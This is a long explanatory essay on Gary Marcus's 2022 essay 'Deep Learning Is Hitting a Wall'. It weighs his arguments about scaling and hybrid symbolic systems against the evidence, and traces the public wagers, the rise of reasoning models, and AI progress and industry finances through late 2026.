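# Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and the reactions to it

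## What the essay argued

In March 2022 the magazine Nautilus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Marcus argued that deep learning, the dominant method in artificial intelligence, would not produce trustworthy machines on its own and that researchers should combine it with an older method, symbol manipulation.

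### Deep learning and symbols

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. A neural network is made of simple connected units that pass numbers to one another. The strengths of these connections are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs come closer to the right answers. For example, a network trained on many photos labeled "rabbit" ends up with parameters that sort new photos fairly well, without anyone writing a rule for spotting a rabbit.

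A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. Marcus's main example was GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in 2020. A user types some text and GPT-3 continues it.

Symbol manipulation means applying explicit rules to symbols and variables, as algebra, logic and ordinary software do. Marcus illustrated it with school algebra, using x = y + 2 and y = 12. A program binds the variable y to the number 12, adds 2 and gets x = 14. It would do the same for y = 90,417, even if no one had ever tried that number, because the rule applies to the variable y and doesn't depend on past examples. A word processor's copy command likewise works on any text in any document. A neural network that has learned from examples isn't guaranteed to handle every case this way. It tends to do well on cases that resemble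 its training data and worse on cases that resemble it less.

Marcus distinguished having symbols from processing them algebraically. Neural networks turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. He thought embeddings already looked a good deal like symbols, since each word gets its own code, but he found the algebraic processing lacking. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton made much the same distinction from the other side of the debate, contrasting hand-designed symbolic expressions with representations that a network learns from data.

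### The case for scale

Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it with more data and computing power. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen set out an ambitious case for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. On this view, intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale computers had not yet reached. Branwen's evidence was GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. Branwen had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

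Branwen argued that predicting text could lead to something like understanding. In his account, a small network can memorize some sums more easily than it can represent addition. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorize, so with enough data and a large enough network, the simplest way to predict them all is to do the arithmetic. The same would hold for other skills. This is a conjecture about what networks learn in training, and Marcus had to refute it.

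The measurements came from OpenAI. There Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, a measure of prediction error. If a model gives probability p to the word that in fact comes next, its loss on that word is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over a long text. A perfect predictor would score zero. When data and training time were ample, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a very regular way:

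L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, which depends on details such as the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. It cancels out in a comparison of two models. If the second model has ten times as many parameters as the first, its loss is 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, times the first model's loss, a drop of about 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and computing power (exponent 0.050).

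The scaling law has implied diminishing returns from the start, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it that way, with each doubling of model size or data lowering the loss by a few percent. Advocates of scaling could accept this because they were betting that small, steady falls in loss would keep bringing new abilities at a price companies and governments could afford.

### Marcus's case against it

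Marcus opened with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who had advised in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 not one radiologist had lost a job to it. He also quoted Hinton as saying in 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything", but left out the rest of the sentence. In the interview as MIT Technology Review printed it, Hinton went on to say he thought this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", which makes his position more complicated than a faith in bigger networks.

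Marcus began by arguing that deep learning is fine where rough results will do. His phone found an old photo of a rabbit that he had never labeled, and if it sometimes confused baby pictures of his two children, no harm followed. But a single error in driving can kill, and deep learning has trouble with outliers, cases that differ substantially from the training data. A Tesla in its "Full Self Driving" mode met a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road and recognized neither the person nor the sign, so the human driver took over. Another system labeled an apple an iPod because someone had stuck a paper reading "iPod" on it.

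Marcus thought language models had the same weakness despite their fluency. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, had tested GPT-3 on short everyday stories. In one, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, and you try sniffing it, but you have a cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it and die. Grape juice is harmless, but the details resemble those of a poisoning story, and a system that follows the usual course of such stories might well end this one with a death. Marcus wanted to distinguish following such patterns from understanding, since a person who knows what grape juice is would not be misled by those details.

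Marcus also cited a trial of GPT-3 as a counselor, in which it advised a simulated patient to commit suicide. A newer OpenAI system, meant to reduce such faults, produced a solemn sentence about the effect of eating a sock on a meditating brain. All of these examples are single outputs, which prove that the failures happened, but measuring a system's reliability would require knowing how often they happen.

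Marcus's first objection to relying on scale to cure the problem was that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. Kaplan and colleagues agreed with him on this narrow point, writing that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful language tasks. But they added that a smooth curve can hide sudden changes in what a model can do. The gap between loss and ability therefore supported neither side, since abilities might lag behind the curve, as Marcus expected, or jump ahead of it.

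Next, he argued that scaling laws are observations, not laws like gravity, and that they might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. Kaplan and colleagues had already written that their trends must level off eventually, because natural language is never perfectly predictable. They estimated that their equations would begin to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.) GPT-3, which followed within months, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days by Branwen's figure. So a reader of the technical paper in 2022 had good reason to expect some change in the trend before long, although that would not necessarily mean an end to progress.

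### What Gopher and LaMDA showed

Marcus based his claim that scaling was already in trouble on two papers. He wrote that recent work on models larger than GPT-3 showed scaling starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. For this he cited Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021). *Scaling Language Models* describes Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and compares it on 152 tasks with smaller models of the same family, the largest of which had 7.1 billion. All the models trained on the same data and the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates scale. Gopher beat the best of the smaller models by more than 25% on 79 tasks and by less on 57, and it showed no gain on 16.

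The paper supports Marcus on reasoning. Larger models made only small gains in mathematics and logic, and Gopher did worse than smaller models on high school mathematics and abstract algebra. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical or logical reasoning. The results on common sense support Marcus less clearly. Scores rose with size on all four standard tests, but the gains were modest, partly because the smaller models had left less room for improvement.

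Larger models gave more toxic continuations when the prompt was toxic, an effect that leveled off near 7.1 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not grow with model size. Larger models were also better at recognizing toxic text.

The results in Marcus's own source contradict his claim about truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, with no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in the Gopher family rose from 21.7% at 1.4 billion parameters, slightly below chance, to 29.5% at 280 billion. With ten examples in the prompt, the largest model reached 43.7%, still a poor score. Earlier model families, including GPT-3, had become less truthful with size, and Marcus may have been thinking of them. But his claim was about models larger than GPT-3, and no model in those families was larger.

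Marcus summarized the other paper, from Google, as finding that bigger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) built dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and asked paid raters to judge the replies. Scale alone made the replies more sensible, specific and interesting. It did little for safety but improved groundedness, the share of replies making factual claims that a reliable source supports. "No more trustworthy" therefore overstates the finding. "Not much more trustworthy" would have been fair, since on safety and groundedness the models stayed far behind people who could look things up.

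Marcus left out the part of that paper that might have helped his argument most. The large gains came from fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples that people had written or labeled, and from giving the model access to a search system, a translator and a calculator, which is about as pure a symbol manipulator as there is. In one exchange, the model drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. It then queried the search system, found no support for this, and replaced the claim with a fact about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement. With this procedure, sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims.

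### NetHack and the case for hybrids

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. As evidence that symbols were still useful, Marcus cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game with graphics made of text characters. Every game generates a new dungeon, and death is final. He reported that a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1.

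The ratio is right. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organizers' report, shows that the best symbolic program had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural entry, and that symbolic programs took the top three places. But the best neural entry was a hybrid, in which hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a neural network handled only the fighting. The ratio therefore compares a purely symbolic program with a mixture of symbols and deep learning, which makes it awkward evidence for Marcus, who recommends the mixture.

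Marcus suspected that the symbolic programs won because the dungeon is new in each game, so memorization fails and reasoning about things and their relations helps. The organizers gave the more mundane explanation that programmers could write what they knew about the game directly into these programs. The winning team's program had rules for eating fresh corpses until full, eating rations when hungry, and praying when faint, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer. The neural entries had no good way to take in such advice, and they struggled to connect a reward with moves made long before.

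None of the entries played well. The winner's median of 5,300 points was just above what NetHack players count as a beginner's score, and no entry came close to finishing the game. The contest also did not test scaled-up language models, since most of the neural entries were game-playing agents that learned by trial and error. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) later studied larger neural agents and found that scaling alone did not close the gap, which supports Marcus better than the contest does. By July 2026, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had tested LLMs with coding tools and a searchable log of their play. Their best single game reached 25.7% on a scale where 100% is a win, and the best result was 40.8% when an agent could keep its log through five games in the same dungeon. This scale differs from the contest's points, so the figures do not show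 how such an agent would have placed in 2021.

Marcus gave four reasons for preferring hybrid systems. One was that much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, so it would be foolish to make a system relearn it all from scratch. This is a puzzling objection to GPT-3, which trains on exactly such written material. The objection is stronger if it means that the network cannot use a recipe or a database directly and must learn its contents through prediction.

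Marcus also pointed out that deep learning still struggled with arithmetic, so a hybrid might be more powerful than either method alone. He wrote that symbols were already better for working through complex scenarios, querying large databases, and allowing the formal proofs of correctness that chip designers rely on. The essay briefly mentions compositionality, the building or understanding of a whole from its parts and their relations. Marcus wrote that symbols represent these relations more precisely and that both vision and language need this, but he did not develop the point or offer a test of it.

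His remaining reason was that neural networks are black boxes. Engineers can see the inputs and outputs, but when an answer is wrong, often all they can do is add more data. Marcus hoped that explicit symbols would make a hybrid easier to inspect. That would depend on how much of the work the symbolic part does, and he did not specify a design.

Marcus named successful systems that combined neural networks with symbolic methods. DeepMind's AlphaGo paired neural networks with tree search, a symbolic technique from the 1950s that works through possible moves and replies, and Google Search also mixed the two methods. Large companies were starting to invest in such systems, and Marcus wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years.

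### The title and the text

The essay is more cautious than its title, which states as a present fact that deep learning as a whole is hitting a wall. In the text, Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He gave no date and named no test that larger models would go on failing. Nothing in the text rules out further progress, even quite a lot of it, since returns can diminish without stopping and the hybrid systems he wanted included deep learning.

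Marcus hedged his forecast about scaling, which makes it hard to refute, but he wrote without qualification that no single approach to AI "will ever be enough on its own". That claim does not depend on whether scaling stops working. Networks might improve with size for many years and still need symbolic parts to be reliable, or they might stall for reasons that symbolic parts would not fix.

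## Mockery, support and the spread of the slogan

### Spring 2022

About a month after the essay came out, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took requests on Twitter and posted the results. TechTalks' *DALL-E 2, the future of AI research, and OpenAI's business model* (2022) called them fascinating. The essay's title was easy to mock because deep learning had just produced something striking and new.

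That April, Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic," with artwork much like the essay's. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, posted DALL-E 2's garbled rendering of the essay's title. On May 7 LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, wrote on Facebook that AI was not hitting a wall, and that cars with AI driving assistance "aren't hitting walls, or anything else either". That same spring, however, a Tesla in "summon" mode drove into a parked $3 million jet. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) also recalled a May 2022 post by Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" De Freitas still saw work to do in making models bigger, safer and more efficient, but his post shows that a researcher in the field held the view Marcus was attacking.

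The jokes did not address the essay's argument about reliability. *DALL-E 2 shows the power of generative deep learning* printed one retort, that "compositionality is the wall", meaning that a model can draw beautiful things and still fail to arrange them as the prompt asks. The writer Scott Alexander soon made a bet on that point. LeCun gave Marcus a reasoned reply elsewhere, and later in 2022 he told ZDNet, according to its headline, that current approaches would not lead to true intelligence. Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, complained that he had already said nearly all of this, largely in a 2018 paper that LeCun had dismissed as "mostly wrong".

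Support for the essay is harder to document. Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that "hundreds loved it" and "thousands hated it" on Twitter, but this was an impression, not a count. During a debate about scaling, the psychologist Steven Pinker defended Marcus's general method, though not this essay. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker described the puzzles that Marcus and Ernest Davis set for language models as scientific probes, because a model that fails at something people find easy may lack a mechanism that human minds have. Pinker did not think Marcus and Davis had to rest their case on such puzzles as if they were long-term bets, though Marcus was quite willing to bet.

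### The wagers

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk predicted artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2029. AGI means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, offered to bet $100,000 against it and named five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a movie and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
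- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed three. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, because three separate programs would not be general.

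The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, others added money, and the pool reached $500,000 within days, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI, which does not imply that he agreed with Marcus about when it would arrive. Musk never answered, so there is no bet. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk also did not respond to two later offers of a million dollars.

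Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. He and Marcus published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. The bet covers ten tasks. Four come from the Musk list, but Marcus and Brundage left out its cooking task because neither wanted the result to depend on robots. The other six are to write short biographies without invented facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without invented cases, write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

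Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. His side is therefore much harder to win than Musk's would have been. Forecasts from January 2025 reflected this difference. On Metaculus, which hosts the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage but also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030.

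On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. The judges may well disagree, because under the terms they must ask whether a task is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has yet built a system for it. The wave of mathematical results that autumn also strengthened Brundage's case on scientific discovery, though the judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts.

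### From GPT-4 to "there is no wall"

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large advance on GPT-3, in March 2023, a year after the essay. One reader of Marcus's newsletter concluded that deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022. That is a good objection to the essay's title but a weaker one to its text, which said only that the field might be approaching diminishing returns.

Marcus's own summaries of his claim became more cautious. In November 2023, he wrote in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* that he had suggested deep learning "might be approaching a wall". He listed six claims: scale was not everything, nobody had solved compositionality, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), unreliability and misinformation would all persist, and large language models would not lead to AGI without a new paradigm. The list gives compositionality far more prominence than the essay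 did. Marcus was responding to a talk at Cambridge in which, as he heard it, Altman had come around to the same view. The reader who raised GPT-4 pointed out that Altman had also said "we can still push" on large language models.

In March 2024 Marcus graded the essay line by line and marked nearly everything "still true" or "pending". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence. Apart from adding newer examples, he wanted only to soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions isn't progress in all. The grading was a less demanding test than it looks, because many of the lines could hardly have turned out false in two years, such as the remark that AI is a field full of hype. Other lines could have, such as the claim that deep learning systems often make stupid errors, but he gave no error rates for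 them.

In November 2024 *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, needed a correction to credit Marcus. Its writer had not realized that the phrase came from him, "given how much it's entered the lexicon". The post was prompted by an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict its data. The Information had also reported on Orion, OpenAI's next model. Employees said it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better than earlier models at coding. One suspected cause was a shortage of good new text.

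Altman answered on Twitter that "there is no wall". Both men had something to gain. Sutskever now ran a startup with much less money than its rivals, so he would benefit if the largest budget no longer won, while OpenAI needed investors to expect continued progress. But their statements are compatible, since Sutskever was talking about the returns to pre-training and Altman denied a limit on AI progress in general. Obsolete made the same distinction, concluding that pre-training seemed to be leveling off while deep learning as a whole did not.

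### How pre-training can slow while AI speeds up

Two months earlier OpenAI had released o1, the first of its reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, where it can notice mistakes and try another approach. The computing power it spends this way is called test-time compute. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use the extra time well. The model attempts many problems, a checker marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explains that the two methods help each other, because a model with more time to think finds more correct answers, which provide material for more training.

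Cost explains why these methods could speed up progress just as pre-training slowed. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pre-training and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much pre-training would cost another $900 million and, according to the scaling laws, reduce prediction error only modestly. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would cost another $9 million. Even if both methods have diminishing returns, the company can make several large increases in reinforcement learning before it costs as much as pre-training. In an extreme example from poker, quoted by Obsolete, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that letting a program think about a hand for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

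Test-time compute has limits of its own. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed scores rising in a fairly straight line against a logarithmic axis for computing power, so each equal gain in score required several times as much computing power as the one before. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, summarized an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, who expected test-time compute to help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and coding. A model that has never seen the idioms of a rare language can't work them out by thinking longer. They also distinguished ability from reliability. A food delivery app that works 80% of the time can deliver food, but few people would keep using it.

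Marcus took the new methods as vindication. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched o1 with its R1 model, he argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months — and especially the DeepSeek era* that he had predicted the need for something beyond larger language models. He admitted that he "wrote the essay too soon" and did not anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. His argument is fair against anyone who had claimed that more data and larger models would be enough. It gives less support to the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, since o1 and R1 are themselves large neural networks and reinforcement learning is a standard way of training them. This leaves open whether R1's rule-based checks make it a hybrid.

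### GPT-5 and the road to AGI

By then Marcus was using "wall" mainly for a third idea, that scaling would not lead to AGI. This claim could be true even if models improved every month, so long as they fell short of AGI. About ten days after the DeepSeek piece, he wrote in Fortune that about half a trillion dollars had gone into a failed premise. He expected test-time compute to help with mathematics and code, where companies can generate plenty of verified examples, but to do poorly in the open-ended real world.

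Marcus and Altman were still on bad terms. Wilkins reported in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that after Marcus criticized Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest".

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and for a few weeks the skeptics seemed to have won. Altman said the company had "totally screwed up" the launch and spoke of a bubble. An MIT survey found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and the S&P 500 lost $1 trillion. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Marcus called the model "an immense disappointment". He was milder in *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025), saying that GPT-5 was not a terrible model but "not the quantum leap" that people had expected. After the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December, he wrote in *"Scale Is All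 You Need" is dead* that the field was finally coming around.

GPT-5 disappointed people, but many of them had expected AGI. Measurements from the following year show that progress did not slow, so the reception was a poor guide to its pace.

### Progress by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model has a one-hour horizon if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

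These tasks have checkable answers, and Marcus expected reasoning models to do well on such tasks. A model that completes a task half the time is also not reliable. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and horizons at a stricter standard of 80% success have grown too. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

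The research group Epoch AI also found progress on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score that is meaningful only for comparing models. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. Six days later, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

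Todd, a writer on AI who is more bullish than most, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone, including himself, had underestimated AI's progress. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but they came closer than the superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events. Marcus was wrong about at least one of these forecasts. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted great advances in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but AI has since solved hundreds of open problems.

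Todd attributes the progress to pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the software that lets models act as agents, and he finds that all four kept working. So even the narrow claim about pre-training needs qualifying, because its returns may have shrunk after GPT-4 without running out.

A panel of 12 experts, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, on November 10, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarized its finding that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running short of new, high-quality data, while computing for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, though it warned that its report would be out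 of date by the time anyone read it. Its findings concern what goes into AI, whereas METR and Epoch measure what comes out, so the two don't necessarily conflict. If the panel is right, companies will have to keep finding new methods to hold the present pace, as they did in 2024.

### The turn to profits

The AI100 panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", since its effects do not show up in economic statistics or in companies' returns. Marcus has increasingly made this his main argument, which gives "wall" a fourth meaning, a limit on profits. He had raised it in August 2023, arguing that companies using much the same methods and data would end up with similar models, so none could keep a lead and competition would push prices down.

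On November 13, 2026, after a sharp fall in technology shares, Marcus wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the bubble appeared to be popping. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had lost 29% of its value in six months. He conceded that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. He also wrote that Anthropic, which was about to go public, would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion. Six days later, Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

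Financial results support Marcus more than share prices do. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. However, Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic passed a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, a level superforecasters had expected them to reach by the end of the year.

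Losses like OpenAI's are weak evidence about whether deep learning works. If several companies can build equally capable models, customers may get most of the benefit because of competition, and the companies could lose money even as the technology keeps improving.

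## Did larger models overcome the failures Marcus listed?

People who say that larger models still make Marcus's errors could mean that the models fail on his own examples, that they fail in the same ways on new examples, or that they are wrong too often for serious work. Newer models get nearly all of his examples right. Models kept failing on similar examples for years, though these failures became harder to find. Whether the models are accurate enough depends on the work, and sometimes on which developer's model is used.

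### Alexander's count

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought he had seen Marcus's argument fail before. In *My Bet* (2022), he described a cycle in which someone releases an impressive AI, and Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial and argues that the task needs real intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model does the task, and the critics move on to a slightly harder one. Alexander expected the same to happen with DALL-E 2's muddled pictures.

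Alexander began with tests that Marcus had published in January 2020. When Marcus had GPT-2 continue a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave a total of five. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version 4.5 out of six. In the grape juice story, the drinker now took a sip to find out whether the juice had spoiled the taste. The half point was for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers. The newer version still sent the lawyer to court in a bathing suit, but added that this was not normally appropriate.

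That same month, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus described a flaw that his collaborator Davis had found in the method. Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. A model that gets each of 20 questions right half the time will fail about ten of them. If it is asked those ten again, it will get about five right, even though the model hasn't changed. Davis reran the whole set of GPT-3 questions and found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, with fewer absurd answers but some new mistakes.

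Alexander described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback. The result of 4.5 out of six is therefore weak evidence that size fixes errors. The comparison with GPT-2 is better evidence because GPT-3 was far larger, although the extra training may have helped there too.

### What would have changed their minds

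Marcus agreed that the models were improving and were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he denied that this showed comprehension. He thought the larger models had more text in which to find patterns but still no model of how the world works, so anyone who tried could make them fail with new questions. Davis did so on his first attempt with a then-popular technique, ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step". He asked when a cow that had died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that burying the cow would take a few hours and the birth of a new one would take nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

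Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Both men expected GPT-4 to be better but still make silly mistakes, and they disagreed about what those mistakes would mean. Alexander thought that understanding might simply be deeper pattern-matching. He asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child scored only 73% to GPT-3's 63%, yet nobody thinks five-year-olds lack some part of the mind that adults have.

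Marcus and Alexander each gave some idea of what evidence they would accept. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus imagined a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3. If it could read whole novels, watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about the characters, he said he would post a video admitting he was wrong. He put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the chance that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. He also complained that Marcus could not name a kind of problem that such models would never solve. A kind of problem that stayed hard for successive models would have counted against Alexander's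 view.

Marcus's condition is nearly impossible to meet because companies did not just make GPT-3 larger. They also added new kinds of training, so he could keep his view however good the models became. Alexander's forecast is easier to check because it concerns errors, but Marcus fairly objected that "based on deep learning" might cover a hybrid in which deep learning was only one of a dozen parts.

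### GPT-4 and the old questions

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers tested it on all 15 prompts from his post, the nine that GPT-2 had failed and the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. GPT-4 answered all of them correctly.

GPT-4's training data may have included these prompts, since Marcus had published them in 2020. It is less clear that this would have helped, because the pages with the prompts also contained the older models' wrong answers, and a model that merely repeated its training data might well have repeated those mistakes. OpenAI could also have written training examples to fix failures that critics had made famous, and nobody outside the company could rule this out because it kept its training data secret. Another reader reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is slight evidence against memorization.

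People soon found other questions that GPT-4 got wrong, such as what the third letter of the third word in a sentence is. These errors may come from the format of the model's input rather than a lack of understanding. Language models receive text as chunks, often several letters long, that don't directly show how a word is spelled.

Marcus's published examples were no longer a good guide to what models could do. In February 2025, Todd complained in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that Marcus still cited failures the newest models had overcome.

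### The image bet

Pictures gave a cleaner test, because Alexander and a doubtful reader called Vitor agreed on the prompts and the rules in advance. In June 2022 they bet $100 on whether an image model would be able to draw these scenes by June 1, 2025:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
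- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art

The model would produce ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts each had at least one picture that was right in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, would decide.

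DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. It usually drew the right things but combined them incorrectly, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later Alexander tried Google's Imagen, replacing the people with robots because Imagen would not draw humans. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he announced that Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts, and he accepted one robot as a farmer because it had a little hat.

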